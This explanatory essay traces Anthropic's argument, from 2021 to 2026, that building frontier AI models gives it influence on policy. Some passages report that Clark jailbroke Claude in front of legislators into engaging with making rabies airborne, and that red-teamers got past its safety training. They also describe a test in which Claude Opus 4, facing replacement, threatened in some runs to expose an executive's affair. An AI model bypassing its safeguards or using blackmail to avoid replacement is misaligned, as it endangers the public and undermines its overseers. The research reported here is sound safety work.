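# Anthropic's case that building frontier AI models earns it influence on policy

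## What does Anthropic claim, and when did it start claiming it?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that builds Claude, a family of AI models that converse, write and program. Seven people who had worked together at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, founded it at the beginning of 2021. They included the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. The founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, which is in most respects an ordinary company. But the law protects it from shareholders who object when it puts its public mission ahead of their returns, as Daniela Amodei explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Her example was a language model that the company judged unsafe and held back for more research, although selling it would have made money.

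Anthropic's leaders say that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, yet they build it. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning that it trains models, such as Claude, that are among the most capable in existence at a given time. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the decision to build AI despite the danger "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The document adds that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and have more effect on wider trends in AI, "including policy issues and industry norms".

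That sentence contains three arguments. The research argument is that useful safety research requires building and studying frontier models. The race to the top is Anthropic's hope that its safety practices will push competitors to adopt similar ones. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values. The policy argument is that building frontier models gives Anthropic influence on public policy.

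These arguments need to be considered separately because one can fail while the others hold. A company could make real discoveries about its models and find that no legislator cares. Competitors could copy a safety practice because customers want it, without any official being involved. The critical essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes the mechanism in similar terms, as turning safety into a selling point that puts pressure on rivals. And officials might listen closely to a company whose research produced little. All the arguments rest on the premise that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. If Anthropic's own work brings it closer, that is a drawback to weigh against the benefits in each argument.

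### Before 2023

The *Constitution* dates from January 2026, five years after Anthropic was founded. The policy argument is hard to find in the company's first two years, which is a little surprising, because OpenAI, the founders' former employer, had already made a similar one. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AI's effects on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but it did not explain why. The charter also lists no authors, so it is poor evidence of what the people who later left for Anthropic believed.

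Jack Clark, one of those people, described a more modest kind of influence in a 2019 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, called himself a translator. He said technology companies usually sent lobbyists who knew politics rather than engineers, so neither side ended up well informed. He spent perhaps half his working week explaining general technical trends, not only OpenAI's own ideas, to policymakers, who seldom heard a coherent account of where the technology might go over the next four or five years.

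Anthropic (2021) announced its first big funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. The announcement does not mention policy. The company promised research into making large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and into building human feedback more tightly into their development. Dario Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". The company wanted to hire researchers, engineers and operational experts. One would not expect a funding announcement to explain how a company hopes to influence policy, so the omission proves little.

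The podcast interview of March 2022 is better evidence, because it lasted about two hours and the host asked directly about policy. Daniela Amodei said the founders had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of like-minded people. When asked how Anthropic fitted in among other AI safety organisations, she said it brought a rigorous scientific approach to fundamental research. Dario Amodei gave an early version of the race-to-the-top argument when he said he wanted to work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" without racing ahead of other companies, and to set an example that they might follow. Neither of them said that building large models would lead governments to listen to Anthropic.

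Anthropic had a policy team, which Daniela Amodei put at about 1.5 people out of a staff of 35, with one employee apparently split between it and an equally small team studying AI's effects on society. Its job was to turn technical findings into something officials could act on. It was helping the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, with a framework for managing AI risks, and supporting efforts to give academics the means to experiment with large models. Daniela Amodei had once worked for the payments company Stripe, where regulation was part of daily work, and she was amazed that AI had so little.

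Dario Amodei's view of legislation comes closest to the later argument. He said laws probably work best when they formalise what people in the field have already found to be best practice. A law about a technology nobody has invented yet may not even use the right categories. This view could lead to the policy argument, because if good law copies proven practice, whoever works out the practice has drafted part of the law, and frontier developers meet the new problems early. But Amodei did not make that argument. He named academics and nonprofits alongside companies as sources of best practice, and his point was mostly about timing.

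When Anthropic announced a further $580 million in funding later in 2022, it mentioned policy in one sentence, as something to study. The company said it was building up "teams and partnerships dedicated to exploring the policy and societal impacts" of its models.

### "Core Views on AI Safety"

The fullest early statement of the company's strategy is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay published on 8 March of that year. A major reason for the company's existence, according to the essay, is that safety research has to happen on frontier models. Anthropic concedes that this does not follow merely from preferring experiment to theory, since one could imagine experimenting on small models. It gives four reasons why small models will not do:

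- Many of the most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human ability, and researchers can make little headway on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. The examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers by reference to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge between them.
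- The worry is about future models, so researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If future large models turn out to be very dangerous, it is essential to develop "compelling evidence" of it, and Anthropic expects that only large models can supply this.

All of them rest on the observation that new abilities can arrive abruptly. Dario Amodei had given an example in the podcast: a model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the sum right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Someone who had studied only the smaller model would not have known that a larger one could do this.

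In a footnote, Anthropic addresses the obvious cheaper alternative of studying other companies' models. It says that access through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model and receive its answers, is not enough, because work on a model's internal mechanisms, or on retraining it, requires developing models in-house. This argument is persuasive about API access but less so about other kinds of access. A researcher with a full copy of another company's model could also look inside it and retrain it, which Anthropic does not discuss in the footnote. In the podcast, Dario Amodei had conceded that academics could do some safety research, including part of the work on models' internal mechanisms, with limited or no access to large models.

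All four reasons, and the footnote, explain why scientists would want a frontier model in-house for their research. Only the demand for "compelling evidence" implies an audience outside the laboratory, because such evidence is meant to persuade someone.

Anthropic sorts the future into three scenarios according to how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough, and the company might turn some of its effort to helping policymakers with other problems, such as shifts of power between states. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but enough scientific work can prevent it, and Anthropic's main contribution is to find safe methods and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's role is to gather evidence of that and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can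 act together to prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation is close to the pessimistic scenario but not quite as bad, the alarm might lead to a halt in AI progress while safety research catches up.

The essay gives part of the policy argument, which is that a frontier developer can find the danger in a real system and show it to those with the power to act. Anthropic does not explain in the essay why institutions would believe the warning, how it would reach them, or whether the company would have any standing with them by then. It also says that the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot. The warning would therefore have to work at short notice, on evidence that experts might still be disputing.

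When the essay was discussed on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, an Anthropic researcher said that the primary goal in pessimistic scenarios was to recognise them and produce evidence "that can persuade the world". The researcher added that opinion inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across the scenarios, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic one would be terrifying. A critic replied that Anthropic was using the idea of sounding an alarm to justify building larger models even in the worst case, while saying little about how the alarm would work and without binding itself to anything. The critic thought that the world in which the alarm comes in time is very close to the one in which it comes too late. In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes on the essay from April 2023, Matuschak asked how the company would relate to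 governments.

The same notes contain an answer of sorts from someone identified as Oliver at Lightcone. As Oliver understood the plan, Anthropic would do a great deal of capabilities research, have "a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous", and then behave better than the others at the table. Oliver worried about how much this relied on trusting the company's leaders. This account is an opponent's paraphrase, but it is closer to the policy argument than anything in the essay.

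### What the policy team said it was doing

Another reader on LessWrong asked why the essay said so little about Anthropic's policy team. Clark, who led the team, replied through a colleague that the essay was already long and was meant to focus on safety. He had helped edit it but could not find a way to include policy that didn't feel "inelegant / orthogonal". That may be the whole explanation, but if Anthropic had counted influence on policy among its main reasons for building frontier models, the subject would hardly have seemed orthogonal to an essay about why it builds them. Anthropic made the claim explicitly later, in Dario Amodei's Senate testimony and in an interview Clark gave to the news site Vox.

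Clark then listed three tasks. The team briefed policymakers on how AI systems change as they grow and how this affects safety, drawing largely on a paper Clark had co-written. It pressed for specific measures, chiefly better ways of testing AI systems, through NIST, and the National AI Research Resource, a plan Clark hoped would let more people analyse the safety of large models. It also answered requests for advice, which had risen sharply since ChatGPT launched a few months earlier.

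Little of this depends on owning a frontier model. Anthropic says in another footnote to *Core views* that the basic facts about growth in computing power and performance are "available to anyone"; its staff add an intuition, from working with the models, about what the next jump will feel like. If the research resource worked, it would make frontier developers less special as sources of knowledge about safety.

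The demonstrations are a better example. Clark had shown Claude to members of Congress interested in AI and, as at every such demonstration, had got past its safeguards in front of them. He recalled "jailbreaking" the model, or using prompts to get around its safety training, until it went along with a question about making rabies airborne. A company with its own model can easily arrange such a demonstration, but by March 2023 anyone could have opened ChatGPT in front of a committee and tried the same thing.

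Clark answered every request, however junior the official or small the country, partly because Anthropic was well placed to give good information. He also expected that, as the stakes rose, policymakers would give more weight to labs that had "showed up" for them before there was any advantage in it. The team tried to give impartial advice, including points that did not flatter the company, such as the serious safety problems of large models. A firm's warning about its own product may well count for more than the same warning from a think tank. But Clark expected officials to remember helpfulness and good timing, and a company does not need a frontier model to offer those. A university department or a firm whose models were two years behind could have taken the same meetings.

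## How is building frontier models supposed to win over policymakers?

Jack Clark stated the policy argument plainly in a July 2023 Vox profile of Anthropic. He said policymakers "don't deal well with hypothetical risks" and need real ones. Working at the frontier lets a company that wants governments to act "show them something that they're worried about in an existing system". Clark was thinking mostly of misuse that was already possible or soon would be. For instance, an earlier version of Claude told users which explosives would suit a terrorist attack and how to make them, until Anthropic changed the model.

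The Vox reporter, Dylan Matthews, suggested that this amounted to building a super bomb so that people would regulate it. Clark answered that people need to see that the super bomb "comes out of this technology", and to regulate the technology before that happens. He said they also need to see where things are heading, which he described as a 17-year-old making the bomb in five years' time.

His answer makes the plan less alarming but harder to carry out. Anthropic needs to build just an earlier system with a fault bad enough to worry a legislator, not the catastrophic system itself. But the legislator sees only a chatbot giving a bad answer, and has to infer in several steps that a catastrophe could follow some years later. The catastrophe remains hypothetical, and Clark said policymakers handle hypothetical dangers badly.

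Clark wants governments to act because of corporations' incentives, which he called "horrendously warped, including ours". He said the commitments that matter must come from governments, and must concern what to do with companies like Anthropic, his employer. He also found it weird that frontier AI was not a government project in the first place. Anyone who shares his view of corporate incentives cannot rely on companies to behave well, and needs a way to get laws passed.

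### The White House meeting

Clark and Dario Amodei had just returned from Washington when they spoke to Vox. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser, had met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) describes the four companies as "at the forefront of AI innovation". Matthews considered the invitation a major coup for Anthropic, and noticed that gloomier think tanks, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were absent.

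Meta, the owner of Facebook, was not there either. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an official told CNN the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products. This is good evidence that frontier status can get a company invited to such meetings. But the officials applied no precise test and seem to have gone by which companies looked to be ahead. Meta had one of the largest AI research groups in the world, while Anthropic had barely any consumer product, since only selected users could try Claude at the time.

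The readout also suggests that the invitation had fairly modest value. The meeting gave Anthropic a chance to be heard, but by this account officials did much of the talking. They told the chief executives about their concerns, reminded them of their duty to make products safe before release, and pressed them to be more open, to let others evaluate their systems and to secure those systems against attack. President Biden "dropped by", and the companies agreed to keep talking.

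### Why Amodei said he was building

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent several weeks at Anthropic in the summer of 2023 and asked Amodei why a company so worried about AI did not stop building it. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, had told Roose that stopping was the only responsible course for a developer who believed the risk was existential. Amodei gave three rebuttals, which Roose reports in *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (2023). First, he said Anthropic needed frontier models for its safety research. The founders had considered studying other companies' models but decided that they needed their own. Second, he said some advances that make models more dangerous also make them safer, because a model that understands language better can also tell when it is breaking its own rules. Third, he argued that if everyone with moral concerns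 about AI refused to build it, only people who ignored those concerns would build it.

None of these is about policymakers. Roose did link the company to Washington, but he credited its "safety obsession" with strengthening its executives' influence with regulators and lawmakers. In 2023 Anthropic had both a reputation for worrying about safety and a frontier model, so it is hard to say which one gave its executives that influence.

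Two weeks after the profile appeared, on 25 July, Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he raised the awkward question himself: if the risks are so severe, "why even develop the technology at all?" He gave three answers:

- If people can control the risks, the benefits will be profound, from faster treatments for cancer to cheaper energy.
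- If the United States gave the technology up, it would hand the power, along with the risks, to adversaries who do not share its values.
- The best remedies for the risks of powerful AI often involve powerful AI. Being at the frontier therefore puts Anthropic in a strong position to develop safety techniques, "and also to see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today".

Only that last clause makes the policy argument; the rest of the answer is the research argument. Amodei claimed less than Clark had. He said that a frontier developer can see a danger coming and warn of it, but he did not say that anyone would believe the warning. In his spoken statement he left out the three answers and said only that he would not have founded Anthropic if he had not believed that AI's benefits could outweigh its risks. Witnesses have little time to speak, so the omission is weak evidence of his priorities.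 Still, in the same month that the head of policy gave influence on policymakers as a reason for working at the frontier, the chief executive mentioned it only at the end of his answer and left it out of his spoken statement.

### The biological-weapons study

Amodei spent most of the testimony doing what the clause describes. His main example was a study of whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in causing harm with biology require specialised knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and the difficulty of those steps helps protect the public. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI systems could supply that knowledge.

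Anthropic worked on this with outside biosecurity experts for six months, and *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* reports that the company spent more than 150 hours with them. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The experts learned to question the model and get past its safety training, using a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public version.

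They found that AI systems at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei called these "the first, nascent signs of risk". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he said there was a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces unless developers put safeguards in place, and that many more people would then be capable of a large-scale attack. When a senator asked what Congress should do first, Amodei named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with some chance of 2024.

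The forecast rests on three trends that Amodei set out earlier in the testimony. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these give growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year in what Amodei loosely called the power or intelligence of a system. The forecast about biology also assumes that the same growth will enable models to complete the steps they still fail at. That assumption was reasonable, since it had often been right about other tasks, but the study could not establish it because the experts had tested only the 2023 model.

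Amodei said Anthropic had already briefed a number of government officials, "all of whom found our results disquieting". In public he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", so he offered any interested senator a private briefing. This complicates Clark's idea of showing people a danger in an existing system. The more serious the danger, the less of it a company can safely show, so most of the audience has to take the company's word for it.

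After presenting the findings, Amodei made three requests. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers. New models should have to pass safety tests during training and again before release. And the government should fund better ways of measuring what models can do, chiefly through NIST. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and said this "may be a necessary outcome". The testimony answers much of a complaint that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made in *Anthropic Observations*, his response to the Vox profile. He wrote that Anthropic consistently failed to call in public for strict enough regulation.

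The warning got a senator's attention. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, opened the hearing by repeating Amodei's points about chips and algorithms, and said that the worst biological dangers might be two years away or less.

The dates in the forecast have since arrived. In early 2025, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, its results on a biology test alarmed the Anthropic team responsible for such tests. According to Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which retells an investigation by Time, the team spent hours on the results in a hotel room and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

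In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its models would help someone carry out a biological attack. But its executives told Time in February 2026 that it had also lacked evidence strong enough to persuade governments and rivals. The company was then overhauling its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary policy on catastrophic risks it had introduced in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023).

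This should have been a good case for the policy argument, because Anthropic had given two years' warning, had the models in-house and employed people to test them. But "we cannot rule it out" justifies a company's precautions better than it persuades a sceptical official. A test can show that a model answers hard questions about biology. It is much harder to show that a person with the model would succeed where the same person with textbooks would fail, and nobody can responsibly run that experiment to the end. Owning the model does not help with this. Claims about computer security are easier to verify, because the owner of a program can check whether a reported flaw is real, so Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview may be a fairer test of Clark's idea.

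### Building the model or only testing it

Clark's and Amodei's accounts combine several advantages: demonstration, early information, access to policymakers, and credibility with them. A company might need to build frontier models to gain some of these advantages but not others.

A demonstration seems to require only testing a model, not building one. The biosecurity experts in Anthropic's study had not built Claude. They needed expertise, time and a version of the model without the public safeguards. Amodei said in the testimony that it would be "natural for third parties and government to take a lead" in such work, especially where they have specialised knowledge. Building a model also doesn't guarantee that it will be tested well. Blumenthal recalled at the hearing that another company with its own model had apparently used graduate students for the task that Anthropic gave to leading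 biosecurity experts.

Early information is the advantage most closely tied to building. A developer watches a model improve during training, uses it internally before anyone outside has seen it, and knows what it plans to train next. Roose reports that Anthropic built a version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and kept it from the public for fear of misuse. During those months, its staff knew something about the state of AI that almost no government did. But the surge in officials' requests for advice, which Clark described in 2023, came after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Early knowledge has little effect on policy until the developer shares it, and in this case a rival's product did far more to get governments' attention.

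A frontier developer also has early access only to its own models. Governments could learn about all frontier models by requiring every developer to report what it finds. Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether they would favour a duty to report serious problems, and all of them, including Amodei, nodded.

The evidence on access is more mixed. The White House invited companies because they were leading the field, and it probably would have left out a company two years behind, as it did Meta. Congress has drawn on a wider group. Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced a hearing with both academic and industry leaders, and two of the three witnesses were professors who had built no frontier model. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had pioneered the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell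 of Berkeley had spent a decade working on how to control machines more capable than people. The third witness was Amodei, whom Axios (2023) introduced that morning as the head of a company "known for being slow and careful" in releasing its products, so Anthropic's restraint may have helped get him invited.

The professors spoke for as long as Amodei did and asked for more regulation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, records Bengio calling for licences and Russell calling for a regulatory agency and the compulsory recall of systems that break the rules. Amodei said he was open to any administrative arrangement that got tests in place quickly. He also had the biology study, and neither professor brought anything comparable. But Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns with the Senate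 that March, as Amodei pointed out. Matheny was not fully independent of Anthropic, since he was also among the first trustees of a body it was creating to elect part of its board.

Building a frontier model may hurt a company's credibility as much as it helps. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, began by asking Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. He asked whether Anthropic planned to put Claude into Google's search engine, and whether it instructed the model not to help massive companies make a profit. Amodei replied that Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computer hardware. Nobody asked the professors such questions. Bengio told the senators that many academics were a good yardstick, though not a perfect one, because they have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect.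 He also thought that the organisations preparing defences against rogue AI should not be run for profit.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, took this reasoning further when he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). Hinton and Bengio had authority because they had helped invent the technology. That is a kind of building, but neither needed to own a current model to keep that authority.

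Anthropic's warnings about its own product and Clark's remark about warped incentives run against the company's interest, which makes them easier to believe. But a warning about a very powerful product is also an advertisement for it. In 2023, Roose reported that sceptics saw such fears as a backdoor marketing tactic. Three years later, a New York Times opinion piece, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, dismissed Anthropic's white papers as "earnest pseudoscience". Anthropic cannot settle this by issuing more warnings, because the same sceptics will take each one as more marketing, whereas a tester with nothing to sell would not face that suspicion.

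Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now test some frontier models before release. They can show ministers or legislators what a model can do without asking them to trust a company's account of its own product.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that all these outsiders depend on developers. The biosecurity experts could do their work because Anthropic built them a special interface. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says that Anthropic has given selected researchers access to Claude since 2022, before the model was on sale, but Anthropic chooses them. Developers can also refuse access. Russell told the senators that he had spent three years negotiating a research agreement with a large internet platform, only for the platform to back out. An official at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries,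 told him that he was about the tenth person this had happened to. Russell was talking about social media data, but a tester of AI models is in much the same position. A tester who receives a nearly finished model for a few weeks also learns little about how it behaved during training or what the developer's staff are doing with it.

This is a strong reply about early information. For demonstrations, it shows only that some developer has to cooperate, and unless the others would refuse, that is no reason for Anthropic to build. In 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei observed that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all voluntarily giving independent researchers advanced access. Companies can withdraw voluntary access, though, and one developer that reliably grants it makes it harder for the others to stop.

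A law could achieve the same thing more securely by requiring every developer to give qualified testers access. Amodei called for mandatory testing in 2023. In June 2026, he again urged the government to require it, saying that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing for the gravest risks mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If he succeeds, outside testers will depend much less on the goodwill of companies like his.

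## How has the argument changed since 2023?

In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that working at the frontier let Anthropic see dangers early, and he asked for compulsory safety tests. By 2025, he and Clark were talking at least as much about China and jobs, and their main public statements no longer called for compulsory tests. In 2026, Amodei asked for the tests again, in more detail. He then asked for permission for frontier developers to agree among themselves to slow down, which only they could use.

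### China and jobs

In March 2025, Amodei described a plan that Anthropic had just sent to the White House's science office. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Half of the plan concerned security. Amodei wanted the government to keep its export controls on advanced chips, which he called the most important policy for American national security in any field. He also wanted a government body to keep testing models for biological and nuclear dangers, and he wanted AI companies to get help against industrial espionage. The other half concerned opportunity. He wanted faster approval of medical treatments, perhaps fifty gigawatts of extra power for the industry by 2027, and better measurement of AI's effects on the economy.

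Amodei considered the economic worries "just as existential" as those about national security. He forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and mentioned the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's analysis of how people use Claude. The index gave Anthropic something new to offer officials. Outside experts can test a model for dangerous knowledge, but only the company running it can see what customers do with it. But that advantage comes from having customers, and a popular model a year behind the frontier would supply much the same data.

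On 25 June, Clark testified to the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His main points in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) were that America can win the race to build powerful AI and that it must also get safety right. He thought such AI was possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

Clark still used demonstrations. In one, Anthropic had made Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark acknowledged that the situation was extreme and that such behaviour had not appeared in the real world. He drew a lesson about national advantage, saying that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China", but offered no evidence that anyone could manage it at home. He also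 said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly. If so, an outside tester could have discovered the problem without building any of them.

Clark also compared Claude with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated R1, which refused to answer four. Two Claude models refused 13 and 12, about three times as many as R1 but still only about half of the questions.

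Clark asked the committee for stronger export controls, more government capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. He welcomed the government's decision to continue its voluntary testing agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement with NIST, signed in August 2024, policymakers got "early visibility into the cutting edge of AI development", while the company kept full control over whether and when to release a model.

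Clark's request about federal agencies would also have brought Anthropic business. He wanted them to buy directly from AI labs and to add AI to every task in which their staff process text, images, audio or video. In 2023, Amodei had described a danger to senators and asked them to constrain companies like his. Two years later, Clark was also speaking as a supplier to a customer. He told the committee that some dangers are hard to test for, "which underscores a need for trust in AI model developers", although he had earlier told Vox that those developers' incentives were horrendously warped.

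In September, Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* reported that the company would double its Washington staff and open an office there in 2026. Clark and Amodei were about to visit congressional leaders and committee heads, and this time much of their evidence was commercial. Clark planned to tell them that the technology was generating $5 billion in annual recurring revenue, which was "small potatoes" compared with what was a year away. He expected AI to be a huge issue in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election, with many questions about jobs. He asked for a federal transparency law, and supported a California one in the meantime because time might be short.

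Amodei had made the national argument to the Senate in 2023, but it took up much more of what Anthropic said in 2025. DeepSeek may be one reason, since Amodei told the Council that it was the first Chinese company to match the engineering of the American frontier developers, and that this worried him. Politics is another, since anyone who wanted access to the Trump administration would have talked about China first, whatever they feared most. The administration regarded Anthropic as a drag on its plans, and Amodei went to Washington that December to repair relations. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) quotes a company spokesperson saying that Anthropic and the president agreed on the importance of America and its allies "winning the AI race".

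### Clark's doubts about asking too early

In *Import AI 405* (March 2025), an issue of his personal newsletter, Clark gave another explanation for the missing tests. He wrote that he had so far advocated only "no regret" measures, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. These included independent testing organisations, chip factories, power stations, better security at AI companies and monitoring of the economy. But he increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and that these measures would then almost certainly not be enough.

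He might regret the stronger measures if AI took longer. He wrote that compulsory third-party testing before release would be "extremely costly" because it would slow development and might provoke a backlash. He had seen early signs of such a backlash in the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

Clark had similar doubts about demonstrations. Dramatising a misuse of AI might "break through" to policymakers, but if the danger then failed to appear, they would take the next warning less seriously. Talking about a specific misuse might also give somebody the idea. These doubts considerably qualify what he had told Vox, that policymakers need to see real dangers.

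In the newsletter, Clark was undecided about regulation rather than opposed to it. He was considering the strong measures because he thought he might soon have to support them, and he admitted that he had no answer. His own forecast left little time to find one. Three months later, he told the House that powerful AI could be buildable within about 18 months, but then recommended mostly "no regret" measures, which by his own reasoning would almost certainly fall short.

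### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its RSP, along with an account of what it had hoped to achieve with the first. The original policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic also expected to take its evidence to governments and competitors and urge them to act too. Some of the later safeguards, such as protection against attacks by foreign states, would probably be beyond any single company, but Anthropic hoped that by the time they were needed, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

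Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) turned the policy argument into a procedure, which the company concedes mostly did not work. Anthropic credits the RSP with forcing it to build better safeguards, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months, as its "race to the top" argument predicts. But the RSP's capability thresholds produced little agreement about risk, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, as with biology in 2025. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic wrote that their engagement was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes more capable".

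Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which restraint by one developer achieves little unless the others join in. It writes in the policy that the overall risk depends on "multiple AI developers, not just one".

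Anthropic builds frontier models partly to influence others, so it is awkward if the company can adopt its strictest safeguards only when its competitors do too. It would then need governments more than before, and it had just reported that they were unpersuaded. It responded by promising to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. It also promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as the risk increases.

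### Compulsory tests again

Amodei was much more hopeful four months later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he admits that it had been "hard to convince most policymakers" that anything other than a laissez-faire attitude made sense. People who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app. He says the evidence is now undeniable, above all because of the security flaws Claude Mythos Preview found in software.

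The admission counts against the simplest form of the policy argument. Anthropic had frontier models throughout those years, and Amodei says he and others could see clearly where the technology was going. Yet this did not convince most of the people he wanted to convince.

Amodei defends the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in 2025 as the right policy for the time, partly because they "felt like all that was possible". He also argues that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. He learned this from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When a list of safety requirements is fixed, he writes, those that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest dangers are not on the list at all. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in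 a company's own policy.

The argument about ignorance is a good one, but it fits badly with Amodei's own testimony. In 2023, when the risks were less clear than at any time since, he asked Congress for compulsory tests. In the essay, he describes a steady progression from transparency to binding rules, but he had asked for binding rules first. The retreat can be defended on practical grounds, since a Congress unwilling to require tests might still have required disclosure. But a company that asks for less may seem less worried to officials.

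The 2026 proposal is more specific than the earlier one. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that regulates aircraft, and the main elements are these:

- A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
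- The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers.
- The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

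Amodei left most of this open in 2023. He now also says that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and that governments would then need even stricter measures.

Regulation for public safety takes up only one of the essay's five main parts. In the others, Amodei discusses jobs and taxes, faster approval of medicines, civil liberties, and a coalition of democracies that would share chips with its members and deny them to adversaries. He keeps the broader agenda of 2025 and again calls for binding rules.

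Anthropic's policy page states the same position briefly. It says that Anthropic builds the world's most capable AI systems and therefore has a "front-row seat" to a technology that is improving faster than most people realise. This is a claim to early information. Anthropic adds that the technology "should not be governed by the industry alone", because only governments can make industry-wide rules with the force of law, comprehensively support workers and negotiate international agreements.

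### Permission to slow down

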